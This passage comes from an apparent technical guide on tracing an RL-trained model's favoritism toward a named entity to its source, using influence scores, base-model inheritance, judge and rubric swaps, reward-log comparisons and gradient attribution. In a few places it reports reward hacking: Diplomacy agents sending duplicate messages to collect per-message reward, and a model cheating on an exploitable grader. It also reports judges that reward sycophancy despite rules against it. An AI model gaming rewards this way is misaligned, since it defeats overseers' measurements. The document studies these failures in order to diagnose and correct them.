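*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. A high influence score is therefore a reason to test the suspect pairs by retraining the reward model without them, which takes much less compute than retraining the policy.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this with a related score. They sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and checked whether the copies that fit a given pair better also did better on a benchmark. If they did, giving that pair more weight should improve the benchmark result. They scored 74,508 pairs this way, adjusted each one's weight to reduce a bias toward long and heavily formatted answers, and retrained. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent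 on test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. It fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on pairs where the better answer had the more elaborate style, so the average hardly changed.

The new weights also lowered accuracy from 96 to 52 percent on the easiest test pairs about requests that a model should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed it with an ablation. These pairs had taught the reward model that a full answer is better than a refusal, but in a search for length bias they looked like pairs that reward length. Pairs that favor Norvik could likewise teach something worth keeping, for instance that a good answer names a specific car.

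Weights computed on this 9-billion-parameter reward model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. An investigator may therefore be able to find the suspect pairs with a smaller reward model from the same family.

### What the base model contributes

An influence function always ranks some pair first, even if the preference did not come from the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues looked for preferences that reward models get from the language models they are built on. They used exhaustive token search, which gives the reward model a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scores every token in the vocabulary as the response. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without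 sampling.

In earlier work with this method, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". Another reward model, which the same developer trained on the same preference data but based on Llama, gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom". To find out whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (success, ability, freedom) and with communion (love, family, friendship).

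Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

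The same split appeared in the language models before they were turned into reward models. When words were ranked by probability, agency words ranked higher in Llama 3.2 3B than in Gemma 2 2B, and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. This held for both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + constant. If Gemma is π_ref and Llama is π*, this is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

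score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes, and the difference tended to grow with the size of the models.

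The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and preference data. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then held steady. With samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the amount of data affected the gap, but its source made little difference. Bringing the two models close together took roughly 100,000 pairs.

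Even with the largest amount of data, a reward model based on Qwen still differed from the Llama-based one. Two reward models from another research group, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

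### Why clean labels are not enough

It follows that perfectly fair labels do not rule out an inherited preference. Suppose the annotators never saw the name Norvik, but they consistently chose answers that recommended reliable products. If the base model learned from its pretraining text to associate Norvik with reliability, the reward model may score Norvik answers higher. Every label would be correct, and an auditor who read the whole file would find nothing. Christian and colleagues did not establish how the values pass from the base model to the reward model, and they tested broad values and not companies, so this is only one way in which it might happen. (The responses in the pairs can also pass on leanings of the models that wrote them, even if the labels are fair.)

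The number of relevant pairs probably matters more than the total. A hundred thousand comparisons of recipes and emails contain almost no evidence about carmakers, so they provide little training signal to change a preference about carmakers inherited from the base model. An inherited preference about an obscure distinction could therefore persist with much more training data than the difference between agency and communion did.

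To test whether the reward model inherited the preference from its base model, the investigator can train a second reward model on the same labels but from a different base model. If the Norvik gap disappears, the original base model was at least part of the cause. If the gap remains, the labels are the most likely cause, although two base models trained on similar web text could share the preference.

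An exhaustive token search is a less demanding first check. The investigator can ask "Which company, in one word, makes the best cars?" and compare the reward model's ranking of every token as an answer with the base model's probabilities. This search misses names longer than one token, so it is safer to score a list of complete company names as well.

### Rubric, judge or both

A prompted grader's scores depend on both the rubric and the judge model that reads it. An investigator can separate their effects by running the name swap with two rubrics and two judges. One of each was used in training. The other rubric covers the same task without the suspect criteria, and the other judge comes from a different developer. The table shows the Norvik–Halden gap that each possible source would produce.

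| Source of the preference | Original rubric, original judge | Original rubric, new judge | New rubric, original judge | New rubric, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rubric and judge, separately | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only the two together | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row could arise if the rubric gives points for recommending "established manufacturers" and only the original judge regards Norvik as established. Changing either the rubric or the judge would then remove the preference. The size of this interaction is the original judge's gap minus the new judge's gap under the original rubric, minus the same difference under the new rubric. It is 0.6 in the last row and zero in the others. Because this calculation combines four averages, its standard error is about twice that of a single gap, so detecting an interaction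 takes about four times as many pairs as detecting a gap of the same size.

If all four gaps are 0.6, the two judges may share the preference, or the new rubric may have kept the criterion that causes it. The next step is to try a third judge and a very short rubric.

Experiments on grading suggest that judges and rubrics interact. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade the same student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points. A constant difference like this cancels out of the Norvik gap because the same judge scores both versions. But when Sunkavalli reworded the rubric for English essays, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient changed considerably (a rank correlation of 0.56), so the rewording affected some judges more than others. For Portuguese essays, the order stayed much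 the same (0.89).

The choice of judge seems to matter less when the rubric is detailed. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), differences between judges accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in scores when each exam question came with a detailed rubric. Without one, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. This result may not apply to requests for advice about cars, which, unlike exam questions, have no official answers. Agreement between judges also doesn't rule out a bias that all of them share.

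The rubric's wording can affect a judge's scores independently of the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicted judges' scores better than chance from the rubric's text alone, although this doesn't prove that the wording caused the scores. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed that small changes to a rubric can shift a judge's preferences while its benchmark scores hold steady.

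### When the written rules say the opposite

A judge can also reward something that its instructions discourage. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave three models Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document about how Claude should behave, and asked each model to rank responses by the document's principles. Each model also scored the responses on 89 specific behaviors drawn from the constitution. The researchers then looked for the weights on these scores that best predicted each model's rankings.

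The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, but near zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's rankings therefore rewarded sycophancy despite the written rule against it. The constitution was the same in all three cases, which suggests that the difference came from the judge. However, each model also scored the behaviors and generated many of the responses, which could explain some of the difference. Still, an investigator who finds a rule requiring equal treatment of companies should not conclude that the grader follows it.

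Separate weights make such a problem visible and let researchers correct it directly. When Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy to the reward and trained new models on responses selected using the new reward, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This also held for arguments, a type of text they had left out of the training.

In another experiment, the researchers planted a bias in the labels for a task that involved recommending one of two jobs to a person. They switched a growing share of the labels to favor the job that matched the stereotype for the person's gender. Ordinary reward models learned the bias, and so did the policies trained on their selections. The policies trained with the weighted behaviors changed little. One of those behaviors was treating people differently because of their gender, but its score doesn't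 record which gender benefits, so the reward couldn't directly represent the stereotype. The comparison somewhat favors the weighted reward, because its training data also included unaltered rankings from three other tasks, while the researchers fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on the altered job data alone.

A weighted reward with no item for carmakers would similarly have trouble learning a preference for Norvik from biased labels. The judge could still favor Norvik when it scores the individual items. The total gap between the Norvik and Halden versions is then the sum, over all items, of each item's weight times its score difference. If most of the gap comes from an item such as "recommends an established manufacturer", the investigator should look at the rubric first. If it comes from "states facts accurately", and the two versions are equally accurate, the judge is the more likely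 source.

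## Comparing rewarded rollouts that do and do not mention the entity

If the developer kept its training logs, an investigator can check whether rollouts that mention an entity scored higher than rollouts that don't. Unlike swap tests, which score answers the investigator has altered, this comparison uses rollouts the policy actually wrote and the scores they earned in training. OpenAI made this comparison to find out why its models kept writing about goblins. Its report is the fullest public account of tracing a habit to a reward, although the habit was using a word, not loyalty to a company or person.

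### The goblin investigation

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its writing for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

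*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs, so a count means little without a baseline of similar conversations. Mentions of goblins, for example, might have become more common because more people were asking about fantasy games. At the time, the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

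The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a lead. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the prompt alone could have caused this concentration. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and a model might mention goblins while following that instruction even if no reward had favored them. OpenAI suspected training because the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next.

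The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets, which the post doesn't give. If mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward, outputs that mention them would still score higher in about half of the datasets by chance. A figure of 76.2 percent requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21), and with 21, such a reward would reach 16 or more about 1.3 percent of the time. If the company had audited 20 such rewards independently, the chance that at least one would reach 16 is about 24 percent. With ten times as many datasets, the same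 percentage could not plausibly be due to chance.

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions over training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, the rate might have gone from 1 percent to 3 percent with the prompt and from 0.01 percent to 0.03 percent without it. One would expect this if training raised the word's logit by a similar amount everywhere, because adding a constant to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by a roughly constant factor.

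Reused outputs could also pass the habit on to the next model, and the company found many examples containing the two words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but its use of the words rose again compared with GPT-5.4. The company added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt to suppress the words.

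### What the goblin evidence leaves open

The post doesn't report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have isolated the reward's effect. The repair doesn't isolate that effect either, because it changed the reward and the training data together. The only decline the post reports, in GPT-5.4 Thinking, came from retiring the Nerdy personality. Since that setting produced two-thirds of the mentions, removing it would have cut the total sharply even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

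The post also gives the direction of the reward difference but not its size, and it mentions no control for quality. The Nerdy reward was meant to favor playful writing. If outputs with goblins were more playful in other ways too, they would have scored higher even if mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward. The published comparison therefore does not fully support the company's statement that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures." The post does not explain why the policy began writing about goblins.

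The spread to other prompts is easier to check, because other researchers have reproduced something like it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", a Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under the others. The habit spread much less from some other training prompts. In one experiment with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

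The difference seems to depend on how unusual the training prompt is. Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Across four behaviors and 15 prompts, habits stayed more confined when the prompt moved this activity farther, with an average correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for Llama.

The Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor, so these results alone suggest that its goblins should have stayed mostly under that prompt. A further experiment may explain why they spread. When the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, and then trained it on goblins under persona prompts, the average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Reusing goblin-filled outputs as ordinary SFT examples might have had a similar effect on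 OpenAI's models.

Zhao and colleagues also saw a rewarded habit spread. They used GRPO to train a model on programming problems under a "Programmer" prompt, with a grader that the model could cheat. After training, the model cheated in 49.8 percent of responses under that prompt and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that forbade cheating. So if a reward favors Norvik only in a shopping assistant, the investigator should expect some favoritism in other products too. The best place to start looking for the reward is the setting where the favoritism is most concentrated.

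### Turning the comparison into a procedure

The same method works for a company or a politician:

1. Collect rollouts with their prompts, their environments and the separate score from each term of the reward.
2. Group the rollouts by prompt and keep the groups in which some mention the entity and some don't.
3. Within each group, and for each reward term, subtract the average score of the rollouts without the entity from the average score of those with it.
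4. Average these differences over the groups in each environment, then compare the environments.

Grouping by prompt matters because some questions are easier than others. Suppose answers about city driving average 2.5 points and mention Norvik 10 percent of the time, while answers about car taxes average 1.5 points and mention it 1 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, answers that mention Norvik average 2.41 points and answers that don't average 1.98, even if the name never affects a score. GRPO subtracts each group's average score from the scores in that group, so these differences between prompts don't train the policy to mention Norvik more or less often.

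The comparison can use only groups in which some rollouts mention Norvik and others don't. If each group has eight rollouts and 2 percent of rollouts mention Norvik, about 15 percent of groups are mixed in this way. At a mention rate of 50 percent, more than 99 percent are, but mixed groups become rare again once nearly every answer mentions Norvik. Logs from the period when the preference was growing are therefore the most useful. The investigator should also separate recommendations from warnings, since an answer that advises against buying a Norvik also mentions it.

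Suppose the shopping assistant's reward has three terms. A program checks the facts in each answer, a reward model scores helpfulness, and a prompted grader scores how well the answer fits the persona of a confident adviser. The table shows how much higher Norvik rollouts scored than other rollouts for the same prompts, with 400 mixed groups in each environment. Each score already includes the term's weight in the total reward.

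| Environment | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cars | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Family cars | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Long journeys | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Repairs | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If the differences between groups have a standard deviation of 0.4, each environment's figure has a standard error of 0.02. Every accuracy and helpfulness difference is then within the noise, while the persona difference is at least nine standard errors from zero in three environments. The total alone would show that training pushed the policy toward Norvik, but not which grader to examine.

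The persona grader gives higher scores to rollouts that mention Norvik in three environments, so the problem is probably in that grader and not in one environment's questions or search tool. The difference disappears in the repair environment, possibly because answers about repairs rarely recommend buying a car. If the accuracy term had favored Norvik in a single environment, the investigator would first check how often Norvik was the correct answer there.

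Counting only how many differences are positive, as in OpenAI's 76.2 percent, would give 75 percent for persona and 50 percent for each of the other terms. With only four environments, that gap could easily be due to chance. The sizes of the differences and their standard errors provide much stronger evidence.

### When better answers happen to mention the entity

Even within one prompt, rollouts that mention Norvik may differ in quality from those that don't. Suppose the persona grader gives 2.0 to every thorough answer and 1.0 to every sketchy one, whichever carmaker it recommends. If 80 percent of the Norvik answers are thorough but only 40 percent of the others are, the Norvik answers average 1.8 and the others 1.4. The Norvik answers score 0.4 higher on average, even though changing the carmaker's name in any answer would not change its score.

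Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, found an association of this kind in a real training run. They trained a Qwen model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Among rollouts for the same prompt, successful ones repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones. As training went on, the model used checking phrases more often after reaching the right answer. Splitting these rollouts by whether they repeat the answer would make the correctness reward appear to favor repetition, although the program that computes the reward ignores how often an answer appears.

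A reward gap caused by quality still affects training, since GRPO can reinforce mentions of Norvik along with thoroughness. Researchers have deliberately tied quality to a bias to study this. The raw gap shows which way training pushes the policy, but the investigator has to control for quality to learn whether the grader responds to the name.

One way is to compare thorough Norvik answers only with thorough answers to the same prompt, and sketchy ones with sketchy ones. In the example above, both gaps are zero. If there are too few close matches, the investigator can fit

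score = prompt average + b · (mentions Norvik) + c · quality

and read the remaining gap from b. The measure of quality should come from outside the suspect reward term, ideally from a judge that scores answers with the carmakers' names hidden. A judge that favored Norvik would rate its answers as better, and matching on those ratings would hide the bias. Matching also removes only the differences that the judge measures. If Norvik answers are equally thorough but sound more confident, some of the remaining gap may be a reward for confidence.

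Another way is to edit the name out of a logged rollout and score it again, but here too the rewrite may change other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model penalized typos, while the first letter should have made no difference. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o was told to make it begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

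The researchers solved this by rewriting the rewritten version back again. The new review began with a vowel, had no typos, and scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so comparing the two rewrites gave the right answer of zero. Across the dataset, this estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added. The error grew with the number of typos when they made only one rewrite or just compared average scores.

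Suppose a Norvik answer scores 2.4. An editing model removes the recommendation but also tidies the prose, and the score rises to 2.5. Putting Norvik back into the tidied answer raises it to 2.8. Comparing the original with the first edit suggests that naming Norvik lowers the score by 0.1, while comparing the two edited versions shows a bonus of 0.3. The extra rewriting is cheap: Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

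The correction works if the editor's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature being tested. A brand recommendation could break the first condition, because the editor may delete the reasons for choosing Norvik when it removes the brand and invent more persuasive ones when it puts the brand back. The investigator should check that both edited versions contain the same claims. Rollouts with tool calls are harder to edit, because changing the final answer leaves earlier searches for Norvik in the record.

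### Finding habits that nobody has named

OpenAI could search its logs for mentions of goblins because people had already noticed them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown misbehavior from users' responses, while training logs can reveal some habits before users encounter them.

Developers of AI agents already look for such habits. *SearchArt* (2026) analyzes rollouts automatically because a policy's behavior changes during training and no fixed list of rules covers every exploit. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) combined behavioral statistics from about 11,000 rollouts with a judge model that read 30 pairs of attempts, each pair at the same task before and after reinforcement learning. *AgentOmnia* (2026) compares high-reward rollouts with low-reward ones, then uses a language model to sort suspicious successes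 into reward hacking, judge failures, environment errors and overly permissive rubrics. An investigator could sort high-scoring Norvik rollouts the same way to decide which part of the environment to examine.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such discoveries hold up. They collected 6,400 rollouts from two GRPO runs in which a large Qwen model learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight for territory. Their main analysis used two methods to look for changes in 900 rollouts from the run that improved.

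- Features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers passed the rollouts through a separate model, Gemma 3, and used an existing SAE with about 262,000 features. They found the features whose activity rose or fell over training, and had a language model describe them and group similar ones.
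- Summaries. One language model summarized each rollout and then each batch of rollouts. Another read the batch summaries and proposed ways in which the policy had changed.

The features showed small habits, such as adopting royal titles and a Napoleonic persona. The summaries showed broader changes, including growing hostility toward Germany. That hostility was the closest the study came to finding an entity preference, but Germany was a rival in the game, so attacking it may simply have been good strategy.

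Yan and colleagues tested each proposed change by giving judge models one short excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. Knowing about the change significantly improved the judges' accuracy for 90 percent of the grouped features, 45 percent of the single features and 21 percent of the proposals from summaries. Yet three developers of the Diplomacy environment had rated the proposals from summaries as the most helpful and the clearest.

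In a similar test with 32 volunteers, seven of 12 grouped features improved accuracy. So did one of six proposals from summaries, which was about Germany. Some plausible descriptions made people less accurate. The summaries were at a disadvantage because they described behavior over whole games, while the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. Even so, an investigator should not accept "the policy became friendlier to Norvik" just because it sounds right to someone who knows the system.

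The features also revealed that a rewarded habit had spread from messages to diary entries. The policy earned 0.02 for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, so 50 messages earned as much as the basic reward for capturing a supply center. It learned to send duplicate messages. Yan and colleagues then noticed that it had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Counts from text matching confirmed both trends.

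They interpret this as reward hacking spreading to a similar action. Shared credit might also explain it, since GRPO reinforced everything in a high-scoring game, including any duplicate diary entries. They did not retrain the policy without the message reward, so the cause remains uncertain. In either case, favoritism in an action that earns no reward could still come from reward terms attached to other actions.

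Yan and colleagues also searched for features correlated with reward. When scores rise during training, any habit that becomes more common tends to correlate with reward, whether or not it increases reward. Comparing rollouts within each group avoids this problem because the rollouts in a group come from the same prompt and the same point in training.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features inside the policy. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model learning mathematics, so each feature had the same meaning at every checkpoint. About ten features accounted for most of the change. The ones that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around equations. About 86 percent of the total strengthening happened within the first 50 of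 600 steps, so an investigator whose first saved checkpoint comes later could miss most of a similar change.

One feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the training reward, although the reward required only a correct answer in a specified format. Two curves that both rise over 13 checkpoints will often correlate this strongly. Du and colleagues got better evidence by strengthening the main amplified features in the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, close to the 17.5 percent reached after reinforcement learning. The share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5 to 33.3 percent. This short training run mostly taught the model to put its answers in the required format.

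A preference for a rare name may develop more slowly than a preference for a format. Every rollout has formatting, so a reward can act on it immediately, whereas the rate of the *Forrest Gump* quotation stayed nearly flat at first. An SAE may also have no feature for Norvik, particularly if it was trained on mathematics, but it is more likely to have one for car brands or confident recommendations. If such a feature grows stronger, the investigator can list the companies named in the rollouts where it is most active. For each company, the investigator can then compare the rewards of rollouts that do and do not name it in response to the same prompt.

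## Scoring individual rollouts by their gradients

A reward gap in the logs shows which way training pushed the policy, and often which grader was responsible, but not which rollouts taught the preference. Gradient-based attribution is meant to identify those rollouts without retraining. A rollout gets some of the credit if it moved the weights in a direction that also makes Norvik recommendations more likely.

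### From one update to a score

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed the simplest version, TracIn, for supervised learning. Let f(θ) measure the behavior, such as the log of the probability that the policy recommends Norvik. An update moves the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

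f(θₜ₊₁) − f(θₜ) ≈ ∇f(θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

In plain gradient descent, a rollout z moves the weights by ηₜ gₜ(z). Here ηₜ is the learning rate, and gₜ(z) is the rollout's training gradient, taken in the direction that lowers its loss. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, this is the rollout's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. Substituting it and adding up the updates that used z gives the score:

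score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · gₜ(z)

For a batch of b rollouts, each term is divided by b. A positive score means the rollout pushed the policy toward Norvik. The scores of all the rollouts add up to roughly the total change in f over training.

The influence function used for preference pairs assumes that training has converged and requires the inverse of a huge matrix. TracIn needs neither convergence nor the inverse. Its practical form computes gradients only at saved checkpoints, because replaying every update would take too much computation. When Pruthi and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits, its estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

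Suppose a policy has only two weights, u and v. It recommends Norvik with probability σ(u), currently 25 percent, and explains charging times with probability σ(v), currently 50 percent. The gradient of a response's log-probability has one entry for each weight. The entry for u is 0.75 if the response recommends Norvik and −0.25 if it doesn't. The entry for v is 0.5 if the response explains charging times and −0.5 if it doesn't. The behavior f = log σ(u) has the gradient (0.75, 0). The table shows the scores of three rollouts, with a learning rate of 1 and before dividing by the batch size.

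| Rollout | Advantage | Training gradient | Score | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Norvik, explains charging | +0.3 | (0.225, 0.15) | 0.169 | 0.27 |
| Recommends a rival, explains charging | −0.1 | (0.025, −0.05) | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| The same, from a batch that rewards explanations | +1.0 | (−0.25, 0.5) | −0.188 | 0.56 |

The advantages in the top two rows come from the earlier batch of eight, which had two Norvik answers and six that recommended a rival. The mean of the eight scores predicts that log σ(u) will rise by 0.0563. The actual rise is 0.0557, which takes Norvik from 25 to 26.4 percent of answers. A quarter of this rise comes from the six rival answers, because making them less likely makes Norvik more likely. The rollout in the bottom row has the largest gradient of the three, but it pushes the policy away from Norvik.

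Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients, but TracIn assumes plain gradient descent. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) calls this mismatch the dominant error from misdescribing the training setup, and reports that correcting it makes scores significantly more accurate.

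### When a rollout changes the later data

Even with the right optimizer, TracIn takes the later rollouts as given, although in reinforcement learning they depend on the earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues estimate a rollout's effect on both the weights and the later rollouts. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that results from removing one sample. At each later update in a subsequent round of training, it becomes

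Δ_new = A · Δ_old + B · Δ_start

The matrix A accounts for the update starting from slightly different weights. The matrix B accounts for the different rollouts that the altered policy would generate, and Δ_start is the change in the weights at the time that round's rollouts were sampled. TracIn omits both matrices.

To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robots for two rounds. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times without each subset, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. They removed subsets rather than single records because deleting one record usually changes the policy so little that the randomness of retraining hides the effect. The rank correlation was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, while TracIn's was 0.06 and 0.14.

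Leaving out B made almost no difference for the robots. It mattered in FrozenLake, a small grid game in which Liu and colleagues did estimate the effects of single deletions, using 256 retraining runs. Including B raised the correlation there from 0.46 to 0.69, while TracIn's correlation was 0.54. All these tests covered only two rounds, so we can learn little from them about a preference that grows over hundreds. A sample's effect can also change sign over time, as in a lunar landing game where some samples that looked harmful in the short run later proved beneficial.

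### Scoring within one training round

Hu and Wu avoid the problem by stopping at the end of each round. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a buffer of rollouts with the current policy, performs several updates on it, and then collects a new buffer. During those updates the buffer stays the same, so TracIn's assumption holds. They score each record in the buffer against one of two target functions:

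- f_action = log π(a | s), the log-probability of action a in situation s. In the Norvik case, s is a question about cars and a is the recommendation.
- f_return = E[log π(a | s) · Â(s, a)], where Â is the estimated advantage and the average is over actions that the policy took at the start of the round. This rises when the policy makes better-than-expected actions more likely.

With the return target, the most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, for instance, some good moves had negative advantages and some poor ones had positive advantages. Removing records with negative scores and repeating the round from the same starting point improved the policy. Filtering every round this way matched ordinary training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. In an experiment on making a language model less toxic, the filter dropped about half the data and cut the total running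 time to roughly a quarter.

The return target would not expose a biased reward. If the grader gives Norvik answers an extra 0.4, their positive advantages are accurate, so the return target counts those answers as helpful. Someone investigating favoritism needs the action target instead.

Hu and Wu used the action target to study a simulated car learning to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the highest-scoring records were those that paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, whatever the traffic. Later, the high scores came from situations that resembled the target. Once the car had nearly finished learning, most scores were close to zero and mostly noise. The most useful rollouts should therefore come from the period when the preference was growing, as with comparisons of rewards.

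Scoring each round separately leaves out how early rounds affect later ones, which matters when a preference builds up over many rounds. In the two-weight policy, if p is the share of Norvik answers and the reward gap is 0.4, an average update with a learning rate of 1 raises u by 0.4 · p(1 − p). That is 0.0078 when p is 2 percent and 0.1 when it is 50 percent. The gradient of f with respect to u is 1 − p, so the rollout scores sum to about 0.0077 for the earlier update and 0.05 for the later one, which gets about 6.5 times as much credit. But the later update had so many Norvik answers to learn from only because earlier rounds had made them common, and the early rollouts get no credit for that. Hu and Wu acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. A score does not estimate how the finished policy would differ without the rollout.

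### Filters that improve training

Scores of this kind can make language models better at reasoning. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, added them to PPO in a method they call I-PPO:

1. Compute the gradient that would make the policy more likely to write a set of trusted solutions.
2. Score each rollout by the inner product of its own gradient with that one.
3. Drop the rollouts with negative scores, and weight the others in proportion to their scores.

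The experiments tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and social reasoning. I-PPO's improvement over other training methods was statistically significant in 36 of 45 comparisons. The smallest model answered 46.1 percent of grade-school mathematics problems correctly after I-PPO, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary PPO. Dropping half the rollouts at random worked less well than I-PPO, so the scores contained useful information. According to labels from GPT-4o, rollouts with correct answers but negative scores were also more likely to have faulty or missing steps.

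None of this shows that the scores can be used to find the cause of a behavior. The experiment targeted good reasoning in general and had no known set of rollouts for the method to identify. Dropping rollouts can improve a policy just by making its updates less noisy.

A filter with no behavior target can have the same benefit. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, removed rollouts whose gradients pointed against the average gradient of their batch. On grade-school mathematics, a small Gemma model trained with GRPO reached 54.8 percent accuracy with this filter and 48.3 percent without it. A method that compares gradients with those of a trusted validation set reached 48.8 percent. Jia and colleagues' filter could also protect a biased reward's effects, because if most of a batch pushes the policy toward Norvik, it removes the rollouts that push the other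 way.

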